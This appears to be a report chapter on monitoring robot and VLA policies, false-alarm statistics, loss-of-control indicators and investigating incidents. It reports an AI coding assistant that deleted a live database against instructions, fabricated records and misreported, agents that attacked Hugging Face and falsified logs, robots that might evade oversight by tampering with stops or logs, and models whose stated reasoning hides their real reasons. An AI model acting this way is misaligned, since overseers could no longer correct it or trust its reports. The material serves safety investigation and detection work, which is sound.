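Growing oscillation is a sign of an unstable feedback loop. Engineers can measure the growth by dividing the size of each swing by that of the one before. The motion is dying out if the ratio is below 1 and growing if it stays above 1. If each swing takes half a second and the swings grow as fast as in the earlier example of a hanging robot, they become five times as big in two seconds. That leaves a supervisor little time to react, so a program has to watch the ratio.

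Other signs of instability can build up over days. The tracking error, the gap between a joint's target angle and its actual angle, may widen as a gearbox wears. Sensor readings may start to arrive later. A motor working against friction or a second program's commands draws more current and heats up. None of these signs would reveal that the box robot had learned to walk to its charger.

Distribution shift may show up in the policy's internal numbers, which can differ from those in training when camera images are unfamiliar. A policy that generates movements partly at random may also produce very different movements from the same image. A third sign is that staff have to take over more often. Suppose they took over twice in March and eight times in April, over the same number of runs. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least eight of the ten takeovers would fall in April about 5.5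 per cent of the time. The rise is worth investigating, but it could be due to chance or a more cautious new supervisor.

A robot that has learned the wrong objective fails in ways that look competent and tend to end in the same place. Another sign is that it keeps completing its old task after the instruction changes. If staff tell the box robot to put the boxes on a shelf and it still delivers them to the conveyor, it probably isn't following the instruction. Staff would see this only if they deliberately changed the instruction.

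A robot evading oversight would behave differently when watched, or interfere with stops or logs. Both signs have possible innocent explanations. A policy may move the robot differently when a supervisor is in view just because the camera image has changed, and a gap in the log may come from a full disk. If the robot uses a language model as its planner, a fairer test is to keep the scene the same and change only a line of text about whether anyone will review the run. Gaps in the log would be more suspicious if they repeatedly began just before a forbidden movement.

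### How a run-time failure detector works

Several research groups have built programs that monitor a learned policy while it controls a robot and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. Most of them work in roughly the same way:

1. At each planning step, the detector reads something from the policy, such as its internal numbers or several alternative movements.
2. It turns these into a score, where a higher score means that failure seems more likely.
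3. It often combines the scores from several steps, so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.
4. It compares the result with a threshold that engineers set beforehand, using recordings of successful runs.
5. If the score passes the threshold, the robot stops, tries a recovery movement or calls a person.

Engineers often set the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, they record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and use the highest of all as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds the other 19 and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20. People most need the detector when conditions change, but the guarantee no longer holds then.

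*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs. When a VLA is failing, the numbers in its last layer often fall into the same region, even for different tasks. In one simulated run, they moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot. The detector is a small network that learns to recognise such changes and adds less than a millisecond to each planning step.

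The main test was whether the detector works on tasks it was not trained on. It was measured by how often a random failed run scored higher than a random successful one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing. On unseen tasks in simulation, the better version averaged 78 per cent. On a physical arm, with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no detector in the comparison exceeded 64 per cent on unseen tasks. On three of the five sets of tests, the detector also raised more false alarms than the threshold was supposed to allow. The paper suggests that scores on the unseen tasks may have followed a different pattern from those used to set the threshold.

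*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called FIPER that needs no recordings of failures, which can be dangerous to collect. It combines two signals, whether the scene is unfamiliar and whether the policy is uncertain, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and can be briefly uncertain during a successful run.

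The first signal measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. FIPER passes the policy's encoding of each image to two networks. The first has random settings that never change. The second learned to reproduce the first's output on images from successful runs, so their outputs are close on familiar images and further apart on unfamiliar ones.

The second signal measures disagreement among movements that the policy generates from the same images. FIPER uses their entropy instead of their spread because good movements can be far apart. For example, a robot can sensibly pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so its movements may fall into two tight groups. Entropy is low in that case, and high when the movements scatter in every direction.

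Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks, with different rules for raising an alarm. The last column shows how much of the allowed time had passed, on average, when FIPER correctly flagged a failure.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signals high, band that varies over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
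| Both signals high, more sensitive varying threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal high, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal high, more sensitive varying threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule catches every failure only because it flags nearly every run almost immediately. Römer and colleagues prefer the third rule, which catches most failures early but also interrupts about a third of the successful runs.

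Generating many movements at every step is slow for a large VLA. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this by comparing plans that the policy has already made. A policy typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan moves the hand left and the next moves it right during the same half second, the policy may be failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if such disagreement persists or if the policy's internal numbers are far from those in training. In tests with two VLAs, it added only 1 to 2 per cent to the planning time. On six physical tasks, comparing plans worked well for detecting jerky motion, while checking the internal numbers worked better for detecting when a robot kept repeating a failed action.

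Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction, because the policy's plans and internal numbers may both look normal. The box robot's walk to the charger could be such a failure. FIPER would probably miss it too, since the route would be familiar and the sampled movements would agree. The detector in *SAFE* might do better if its training included similar failures. It flagged simulated arms that missed their grasp and carried on to the placing step, much like the arm that had learned to lift an empty gripper.

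Detectors can also learn shortcuts. In many simulated tests, a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one continues until time runs out. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found in *RESCUE* that a score based only on elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. They also tested a monitor that counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved. On the measure used for SAFE, it scored 98 per cent over whole runs but only 64 per cent over the early part of each task, where the length of the run did not indicate the outcome.

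### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a detector catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good runs, which would be better than any of the FIPER results above. The box robot fails once in 1,000 runs. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good runs. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are right, or about 1.8 per cent. In general,

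P(failure | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the detector catches, and f the share of good runs that it flags.

The same detector's alarms would be right much more often in a laboratory where failures are more common. If 13.7 per cent of runs failed, as in one of the tests in *RESCUE*, about 74 per cent of its alarms would be right. A manufacturer that reports only the 74 per cent figure could mislead a customer whose robots rarely fail.

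The alarm is still informative because it multiplies the odds of failure by d/f, which is 18 here, and so raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 56. If a second detector with the same error rates also gave an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first one's, the probability would rise to about 25 per cent. Two detectors that read the same blurred camera image would not have independent errors.

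For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most 0.09 per cent of good runs, or about one in 1,100. A threshold that strict would probably miss many failures. A lower share of correct alarms is acceptable if stopping the robot costs little. When 1.8 per cent of alarms are correct, stopping makes sense if the harm it prevents in a real failure is more than about 56 times the cost of a stop, or about 280 dollars if each stop costs 5 dollars.

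The choice of threshold therefore depends on what the alarm triggers. A company could use a low threshold for slowing the robot down and a higher one for cutting its power, especially if the robot is a biped that would fall over. It also has to consider how staff will react. At 400 runs a day, this detector would give about 20 false alarms a day and one correct alarm roughly every three days, so staff might soon start ignoring it.

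Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are affordable when the response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. They count a reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. If a false alarm costs F units and catching a failure saves S units on average, stopping pays only if the share of good runs flagged is below

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × S / F

In the test where 13.7 per cent of runs failed, a detector that recognised every failure immediately would save the whole of each failed attempt, or about 0.23 units. A false alarm would waste about 1.24 units, mostly on the reset. The limit on false alarms is therefore about 2.9 per cent. In a second test, where 11.4 per cent of runs failed, the limit was between 2.0 and 2.4 per cent.

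The real monitors did worse than the perfect one. In the first test, the hand-movement monitor caught 88 per cent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, which lowered its limit for false alarms to 1 per cent. It flagged 7.25 per cent of good runs, so acting on its alarms cost more than ignoring them. A monitor modelled on SAFE, with its threshold set to flag 5 per cent of good runs, flagged 26.5 per cent of them on tasks it hadn't been trained on. No monitor in these two tests was shown to cost less than never intervening. With a deliberately weakened policy, which failed more often, the SAFE-style monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations.

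Alarms can also come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulation's state throughout each run, then restarted it from those points to try different responses. By their cautious estimate, 52 of the 66 failures in the first test had no point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. A scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, let go of any object and pulled back, raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 34. But with one weakened policy, the same recovery lowered the number from 50 to 43 out of 51.

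These results come only from simulation, the researchers chose the costs, and the failures wasted time but hurt nobody. If a failure could break someone's arm, S would be much larger and many more false alarms would be acceptable. A company can still use the calculation with its own costs and failure rates before buying a detector.

### Indicators of a larger loss of control

Failure detectors look for trouble in a single run, while policy researchers have proposed indicators meant to show whether AI systems in general are becoming harder to control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They adapted a method the United States developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. In this method, an indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is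 evidence that it has happened.

The list is mainly for language models and the agents built on them. The last column below covers a robot with no language model, such as one that runs only a walking controller.

| Indicator | Meaning | Does it apply to a robot with no language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a wrong goal while appearing to pursue the right one | No. A walking controller has no means of planning a cover story. |
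| Manipulation | Identifying and exploiting vulnerable people or situations | No. |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | Only as a side effect, like the simulated hand that appeared to grasp an object. |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Only as a learned reaction, such as backing away from anyone who approaches. |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what is allowed | Hardly. The controller can't use accounts or networks. |
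| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended objective in new situations | Yes. The corner-seeking mouse had no language model. |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing the intended behaviour during use | Partly. A fixed policy doesn't change, but worn hardware or an update can change what the robot does. |

A robot whose planner is a language model could in principle show all seven.

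Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviours that appear only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in products or several research findings of the same kind. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several incidents in use. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment and cases that show three or more indicators at once. At level 5, the means of control are fundamentally compromised. The levels mostly describe how far the behaviours have already spread, so they are more useful to officials for agreeing on a response than for predicting what will happen next.

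Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, attempt an actual prediction. They use "loss of control" in the catastrophic sense and give each AI model a score for it:

score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

Motive includes self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability covers autonomy, hacking and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Evasion includes deception, sabotage and hiding abilities during tests. The score is the product of the three factors, so it is high only if all three are present. If a model scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for evasion, the result is 0.2. If evasion falls to 0.05, the result falls to 0.02.

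Huang and colleagues measured the factors with 29 tasks on 13 language models, then tested the models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and another model monitoring it didn't notice. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

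With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also belong to the Qwen family. The scenarios combined the tendencies that the score measures, so some agreement was likely. The result suggests that short tests can predict behaviour in longer simulations, but it doesn't establish that they can predict a real loss of control, and nobody has observed a catastrophic one.

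A walking controller would score close to zero because it can do almost nothing to evade monitoring, but it could still kick a child. Huang and colleagues deliberately exclude systems that "merely fail" from loss of control, so the score doesn't measure whether a robot is safe to stand near.

### Whether today's mishaps are warnings of worse

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even minor incidents can forecast serious failures of control. One of their examples is an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion could not be undone. They conclude that the assistant had found deception useful for reaching its objective. The argument from a case like this to a general warning needs four premises:

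1. The mishap happened because the system had acquired a harmful objective or strategy, such as hiding its mistakes.
2. Developers will build later systems in similar ways, so those systems will tend to acquire it too.
3. Later systems will be more capable and have wider access, so the same tendency will do more harm.
4. Developers will not remove the tendency, or build strong enough barriers against it, in time.

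Someone who sees robot mishaps as product-safety problems can reject the first premise. The Cruise taxi followed a bad rule about collisions, and a child may simply have been standing too close to the robot in the clown wig. Neither case suggests that a later machine will have a harmful objective. More capable robots might even have fewer such accidents, since a robot that recognises a child can stop its kick.

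The coding assistant is harder to classify because it may have created the fake records either to hide the deletion or to make a broken program pass its checks. Researchers could test this by repeating the task after telling the assistant that its user already knows about the deletion. If it still invented records, concealment would be a poor explanation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that the case "proves" their point, but a single incident can't do that without such a comparison.

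For robot arms that follow shortcuts, the first premise has good evidence, at least if a habit counts as a harmful strategy. The second is plausible as long as developers keep training on demonstrations that are too alike. The fourth is doubtful, because more varied demonstrations removed much of the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the argument best, since their written reasoning showed what they were trying to do. But they were language models that could run commands on computers, so they provide little evidence about a humanoid that thrashes while hanging from a rope.

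A product-safety problem can still warn of worse accidents. Whatever caused the hug in Xi'an, nothing stopped the robot before it reached the student. The same weak safeguards would also fail to contain a robot that had learned the wrong objective. A software update may remove the stray movement but leave the robot without a fence or a reliable stop button.

### What near misses can show

A near miss is an event that could have hurt somebody but didn't. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so they show sooner whether a repair has worked. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 100 stray kicks a year and one in 100 injures somebody. A year without injuries after a repair would prove little, because even without the repair there would be a 37 per cent chance of no injuries. A drop to 50 stray kicks would almost certainly be a real improvement, provided the robots worked as many hours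 and staff reported just as carefully.

Staff may not report near misses carefully. If a company punishes people for near misses, they report fewer, even though the robots behave the same. If it starts thanking people for reports, the number may rise even as the robots improve. Reports are more useful if they include how many hours the robots ran, whether anybody tried to stop the robot and whether the stop worked. Without the details about stopping, a dead remote can go unnoticed because the robot happened to stop by itself.

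Near misses also predict only accidents that share their causes. A thousand stray kicks may give a good estimate of how often a robot will kick somebody, but they are almost no help in predicting whether a language-model planner will tamper with its stop button. If a system hid what it did, nobody would file a report. Staff who want to know about evasion therefore have to test for it directly, even if few or no incidents have been reported.

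## Finding the cause of a real incident

To find out why the box robot walked to the loading door, investigators must tell apart four possible causes. An ordinary fault may have moved the robot. An operator or an intruder may have sent it a command. (An operator's mistake is also an ordinary fault, but it leaves different traces, so it helps to treat it separately.) The robot may have learned a wrong objective, or a habit that looks like one. Or it may have walked there deliberately to evade confinement, oversight or shutdown.

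The steps below begin with evidence that can be lost within an hour and end with evidence that may take weeks to collect. Each step also makes the next one easier to interpret. For example, replaying the policy explains little if nobody knows whether the policy was controlling the robot during the incident.

### Preserve the machine and its logs

Many data recorders hold a fixed number of entries and, once full, overwrite the oldest ones. A recorder that holds 90,000 entries and adds 50 a second covers only the last 30 minutes, so if staff leave the robot running longer than that after an incident, the recorder will overwrite the record of it. Cutting the power can also destroy data held only in working memory. Once people are safe, the team should copy that memory if it can, then switch the robot off.

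The team should also disconnect the robot from the network, because an automatic update could replace the policy. Nobody should recharge the remote, since its flat battery may be the best evidence of why the stop failed. The team can compute a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the hashes to somebody outside the company. The team also needs exact copies of the policy, the planner and their settings to rerun them. METR could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had taken it out of use.

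Some of the agents in that case falsified their own records, so investigators should also collect records that the robot couldn't access, such as footage from the building's cameras and the wireless router's log. If a fault or a learned objective caused the movement, the robot's log will normally match the footage, though a power failure may cut the log short. Evasion becomes more plausible if the robot's own software deleted entries from around the time of the forbidden movement.

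### Rule out commands from outside

A robot may accept commands from a hand-held remote, a phone, a planner in a data centre and a maintenance port. Investigators should check the records at both ends of each route. If the remote recorded a command that the robot did not, the command was probably lost. If the robot recorded a command that no known device sent, somebody else may have sent it. Comparing the installed software with the maker's original can show whether an intruder changed it.

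A robot's kick hit a child in Xinjiang, and the AI Incident Database's *Robotics* page says that nobody has established the exact cause. The database's entry on the incident lists teleoperation systems among the technologies allegedly involved. Without a record of the commands sent to the robot, nobody can tell from the outside whether the kick came from a stored routine or a remote operator.

An outside command can also reach a robot through its camera. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a scene or a text that leads a VLA to produce dangerous movements. Such an attack would leave no record of a login or radio message, so investigators should check the recorded images for signs, screens and objects that don't belong there.

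### Check hardware, timing and calibration

The engineers can now compare each joint's target with its actual angle, and each sensor's reading with a distance measured by tape while the robot stands still. They should also measure how old each camera image was when the policy used it.

Investigators need to check the clocks just as carefully. Suppose the robot crossed the tape at 14:00:00 and the supervisor pressed stop two seconds later. If the remote's clock is four seconds slow, its log records the press at 13:59:58. The combined records then appear to show that the robot received a stop command and crossed the tape anyway.

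A defect has to explain this particular movement to count as its cause, because a working robot may have several defects that never mattered. A position estimate that had drifted two metres to the left would not explain why the robot walked to a door on the right. The engineers should also be able to stop the movement by repairing the defect and reproduce it by putting the defect back.

### Replay the recorded inputs

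In the simplest replay, engineers disconnect the motors, feed the recorded images, joint readings and instruction into the same version of the software, and compare its output with the commands in the log. If the policy again commands steps towards the door, it probably caused the walk. If it commands something else, the engineers should look for another program, an altered file or a person.

A successful replay doesn't rule out an ordinary fault, because the images from a miscalibrated camera will still be wrong in the replay and a software bug will still be in the code. This is why the hardware checks come first.

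Even a perfect recording may not produce identical movements. Some policies generate each movement from random numbers, as π0.5 does, and few investigators will be lucky enough to find that the recorder saved them. Computer arithmetic adds small differences of its own. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the usual double precision,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

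(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on other hardware or from one run to the next. The totals usually differ only slightly, but the difference can matter when two movements are almost equally likely. If the team lets the physical robot move, a slightly different footstep also changes the next camera image.

Investigators should therefore repeat the replay many times and count the results. If the robot heads for the door in 34 of 40 replays, the recorded situation reliably produces the walk. If it never does so in 20 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. At that rate, a robot doing the same job daily would head for the door about once a week.

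### Change one feature at a time

Counterfactual replay means running the robot or its policy again with one feature of the incident changed, to see what the behaviour depended on. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of change on robot arms, those that leave the correct movement the same and those that require a different one, and an investigation needs both. Investigators can repaint the charger to see whether the robot still recognises it, then move it to see whether the robot is following it.

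Investigators can use the possible causes to decide what to change. To test for evasion, they can remove the yellow tape or replace the remote with a water bottle, as described earlier. If the robot walks away no matter which object the supervisor is holding, it may only have learned to back away from people holding something.

Editing the recording works only briefly, because once the policy commands a different step, the remaining images no longer show what the robot would have seen. To test what happens after that, the team needs a simulation or the real robot, tethered to a frame with somebody at the power switch. An edit can also change the robot's movement just by making the image look odd. As a control, the team can make an edit of the same size somewhere that shouldn't matter, such as a patch of wall.

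A team that changes one feature at a time can miss a cue if another cue triggers the same behavior. In Chen and colleagues' training data, either the scene or the instruction was usually enough to identify the task. Suppose the box robot heads for the door if it sees the charger or if its instruction contains the word "finish". When both cues are present, removing only one changes nothing, so the team might wrongly conclude that neither matters. It has to remove both at once to see the effect.

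### Search the training data

If a robot learned to walk to the loading door, something in its training should explain why. For imitation learning, investigators can search for demonstrations that end near the door. For reinforcement learning, they need the reward formula and recordings of the simulated attempts.

A computer can do part of this search. When an arm seemed to have carried out a familiar task, Chen and colleagues compared its path with the paths in the demonstrations. On one set of tasks, the nearest path matched a human observer's judgement in 88 per cent of the usable cases.

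A match may be a coincidence, because in a large collection some recording will pass close to almost any point in a warehouse. To check, the team can run the same search for twenty randomly chosen points and see whether the door has unusually many matches. A stronger test is to retrain the policy without the suspect recordings and see whether the robot still makes the walk. Retraining is practical when the last stage of training used a few hundred demonstrations, but much harder when the behaviour may come from tens of thousands of hours of earlier training.

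An investigation that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find, because the company that sold the robot may have only its own recordings, and the behaviour could come from a base model that another company trained.

### Examine internal states and written reasons

Investigators can sometimes tell which task a policy was carrying out from its internal numbers. Chen and colleagues studied 45 runs in which a changed instruction had led an arm to do some other task it knew. They compared the policy's internal numbers in each run with those that each of ten familiar instructions produced in the same scene. The closest match was the task the arm carried out in 34 runs, compared with 22 when they matched only the words of the instructions and four or five expected from guessing. The correct task was among the three closest matches in 43 runs. The internal numbers therefore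 held more information about the task than the wording did.

A match of this kind is only a correlation. The experiments described earlier are better evidence that such internal numbers influence movement, because replacing the numbers redirected the arm. To show evasion, investigators would have to find an internal state that tracks the boundary or the approaching shutdown, change it, and see whether the robot then stays inside the boundary or shuts down. None of the robot experiments described here has done that.

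A language-model planner may have left a written explanation, but it can be wrong. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by arranging the sample questions in a test so that the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), but their written reasoning gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Investigators can test a stated reason by changing the condition it cites. If the planner's output gave a low battery as the reason for going to the charger, they can replay the scene with a full battery. If the robot still goes there, it had some other reason. Reasoning text recorded during the incident is still useful, as METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed, and it deserves more weight than the robot's answers to later questions.

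### What each cause predicts

The table shows what each cause usually produces at each step. Every column has exceptions, so a single cell is seldom enough to identify the cause.

| Step | Ordinary fault | Outside command | Learned wrong objective | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve machine and logs | Logs agree with the cameras, or stop when the power fails. | Logs show traffic from outside, unless an intruder wiped them. | Logs are complete and look normal. | The robot's own software may have removed or changed entries. |
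| Rule out remote command and intrusion | No command explains the movement. | A command, login, altered program or planted sign comes just before it. | No command explains the movement. | No outside command does, though the planner may have issued one. |
| Check hardware, timing and calibration | A reading is wrong, late or missing. | Everything works. | Everything works. | Everything works, except a control or sensor that the robot disabled. |
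| Replay the inputs | The movement returns if the fault is in the software or the recorded readings. | The policy commands something else, unless the command was among its inputs. | The movement returns in most runs. | The movement returns if the replay includes what the planner knew. |
| Change one feature | The movement depends on the faulty part. | It depends on the command. | It depends on a place, an object or a phrase. | It depends on the boundary, the observer or the threat of shutdown. |
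| Search the training data | Nothing relevant turns up. | Nothing relevant turns up. | Demonstrations or rewards favour the movement. | Training may have rewarded avoiding interruptions, or nothing turns up. |
| Examine internal states | They fit the assigned task, or a false reading. | They fit the assigned task or the outside command. | They fit another familiar task. | They represent the limit, and changing that changes the action. |

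### A worked example

Suppose a wheeled delivery robot leaves its route and drives smoothly to a charging dock that the company stopped using a month ago. The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the evidence, the investigators give an ordinary fault a probability of 0.70, an outside command 0.10, a learned wrong objective 0.195 and deliberate evasion 0.005.

They then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each cause. In the replay, staff move the dock and the robot still goes back to the old spot. During the incident, the robot stopped when somebody told it to. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each cause's starting probability by its three likelihoods, then divide each product by the sum of all four.

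| | Ordinary fault | Outside command | Learned wrong objective | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| Takes a smooth path to the old dock | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Returns to the old spot in the replay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Obeys the stop command | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.0014 | 0.00075 | 0.07371 | 0.0000075 |
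| Final probability | 1.8% | 1.0% | 97.2% | 0.01% |

A learned wrong objective seemed less likely than not at the start and is now very likely. The smooth path alone would have raised its probability to 64 per cent, and the replay accounts for most of the remaining increase.

Now suppose that nobody ran the replay and the robot ignored the stop command. The likelihood of ignoring the command is 0.2 for an ordinary fault, 0.5 for an outside command, 0.1 for a learned wrong objective and 0.9 for deliberate evasion. The final probabilities, in the same order, are about 20, 43, 33 and 4 per cent. Evasion is about eight times as likely as it was at the start but still the least likely of the four. An ignored stop command alone does not show evasion, because flat batteries, blocked signals and other people's commands are much more common.

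The calculation assumes that once the cause is given, each piece of evidence is independent of the others, which may well be false. An intruder who can steer a robot smoothly has probably also taken over its stop command. If that raises the likelihood of an ignored stop from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of an outside command rises from 43 to 57 per cent. The starting probabilities also affect the result. Somebody who started with 5 per cent for evasion, and lowered the probability of ordinary faults to compensate, would end with 29 per cent for evasion. Investigators should write their estimates down before they see the evidence, so that nobody can adjust them to reach a preferred answer.

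More specific evidence could make evasion likely. Suppose the team that saw the ignored stop also finds that somebody or something edited the stop program a minute before the walk. The team expects such an edit in half of all evasions, one in ten outside commands, and one in a thousand cases with either of the other two causes. The probability of evasion rises to about 31 per cent, but the probability of an outside command is 68 per cent, because intruders also edit programs. If the team had already ruled out an outside command, the same edit would raise the probability of evasion to about 97 per cent.

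### Finding out why nobody could stop it

Knowing why the robot walked doesn't explain why the supervisor's button didn't work. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits that question because it looks for ways control can fail. It comes from STAMP, an approach to safety engineering that treats accidents as control failures, not only component failures. Engineers normally use STPA before anything has gone wrong, but its list of dangers also works as a checklist after an incident.

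*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes the method in four steps, which apply to the box robot as follows:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be an injured driver, and the hazard a moving robot outside the taped area.
2. Draw the control structure. The supervisor sends commands through the remote, and learns what the robot is doing by looking at it.
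3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Find the reasons why that could happen.

The third step covers four ways a command can be unsafe. A stop command may be missing when somebody needs it. It may cause harm, as when it stops a biped on a staircase. It may come too late, after the robot has reached the driver. Or it may last for the wrong length of time, so that the robot starts walking again as soon as the supervisor lets go of the button. According to the paper, late commands and commands of the wrong duration will probably be especially hard to deal with when an AI system acts faster than the people controlling it.

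The reasons often lie in the controller's picture of the system, known in STPA as the process model. For example, the supervisor may believe that the remote is on when it has switched itself off. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose a remote switches itself off after ten minutes to save its battery, and a robot continues its last task when it receives no signal. Each design is reasonable, but together they leave nobody able to stop the robot. An engineer who tested the parts separately would find no fault.

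The paper recommends working backwards from the hazard to its causes, partly because working forwards produces too many possibilities to manage. It also says that no method guarantees finding every hazard. Its list of causes includes an AI system that obeys a stop command only when stopping doesn't interfere with its own goals. STPA can identify that possibility, but investigators have to replay the incident and change features to find out whether it describes this robot.

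### A black box for robots

Most of these steps depend on what the robot recorded. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder for robots that deal with people. This recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, with reasons if possible. An earlier framework from the same research programme, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), explains that joint positions also let investigators work out the robot's pose.

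Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. Each entry has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code for detecting damage to the entry. The recorder also logs the time on the robot's own clock, in case the two clocks differ. When the storage is full, the recorder writes over the oldest entries.

The draft has three weaknesses for these purposes. Nearly all the useful fields, including motor commands and decisions, are optional, so a recorder could meet the standard and still hold almost nothing about why a robot moved. The checksum can detect a damaged entry, but it is not cryptographic, so anyone who deliberately alters an entry can compute a new checksum to match. The draft also allows the recorder to run as software inside the robot's controller, where a planner that can change files might reach it. A separate device would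 better protect the record from both intruders and evasion by the planner.

Winfield's group tested the idea by staging accidents with volunteers. The third, held in February 2024, involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things (Responsible Technology Institute, *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project*, 2024). *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the story the volunteers acted out. Paul, who wears the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes back to work alone, and a box falls on his face.

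Two investigators who did not know the script arrived after the performance. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the recorder's data. When they looked into why the box fell, they found that all the data in the recorder had dropped to zero, and concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the script called for the power to be cut. Paul's manager had suggested instead that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

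The scuffle was harder to investigate. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But the investigators could not be confident, because an unplanned fault that day had kept the recorder from receiving data from the sensors on Paul's muscles. The fault was typical of the problems real investigators face, and it left unanswered the question of who was to blame for an injury.

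The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the data before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive but incomplete. For example, the power loss appeared as a row of zeros, which could also have meant that the recorder had failed. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working.

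One staged accident with two investigators can't show how often such recorders help find the cause. The recorder in this test also saved data only once a second, which is enough to detect a power cut, but a kick can begin and end between two entries. Recording numbers more often takes little storage. A robot with 30 joints that stores each target and each actual angle 50 times a second, at four bytes a number, fills about 43 megabytes an hour. Camera images, which a replay requires, take up far more space.

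### What the law requires

Two sets of European Union rules matter for robots, and as of October 2026 the important parts of both do not yet apply. The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe.

The regulation deals mainly with changes to software. A machine must be able to identify its installed software and record interventions in it, as the Swedish research institute RISE explains in *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, from the German commission on safety standards, KAN, adds that this covers both legitimate and illegitimate interventions. Such a record would help to rule out an intruder or a faulty update, but it would not include the camera's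 images or the commands the policy issued.

The regulation's 2023 text also requires logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software to remain available for five years after each upload. For machines whose behaviour evolves, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. It is debatable whether a policy that stopped learning before the robot was sold counts as evolving.

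The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further by requiring high-risk systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to Better Regulation's copy of the text. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death or serious harm to health or property. A robot that walks to a door and hurts nobody would probably not count, although investigators can learn from such near misses.

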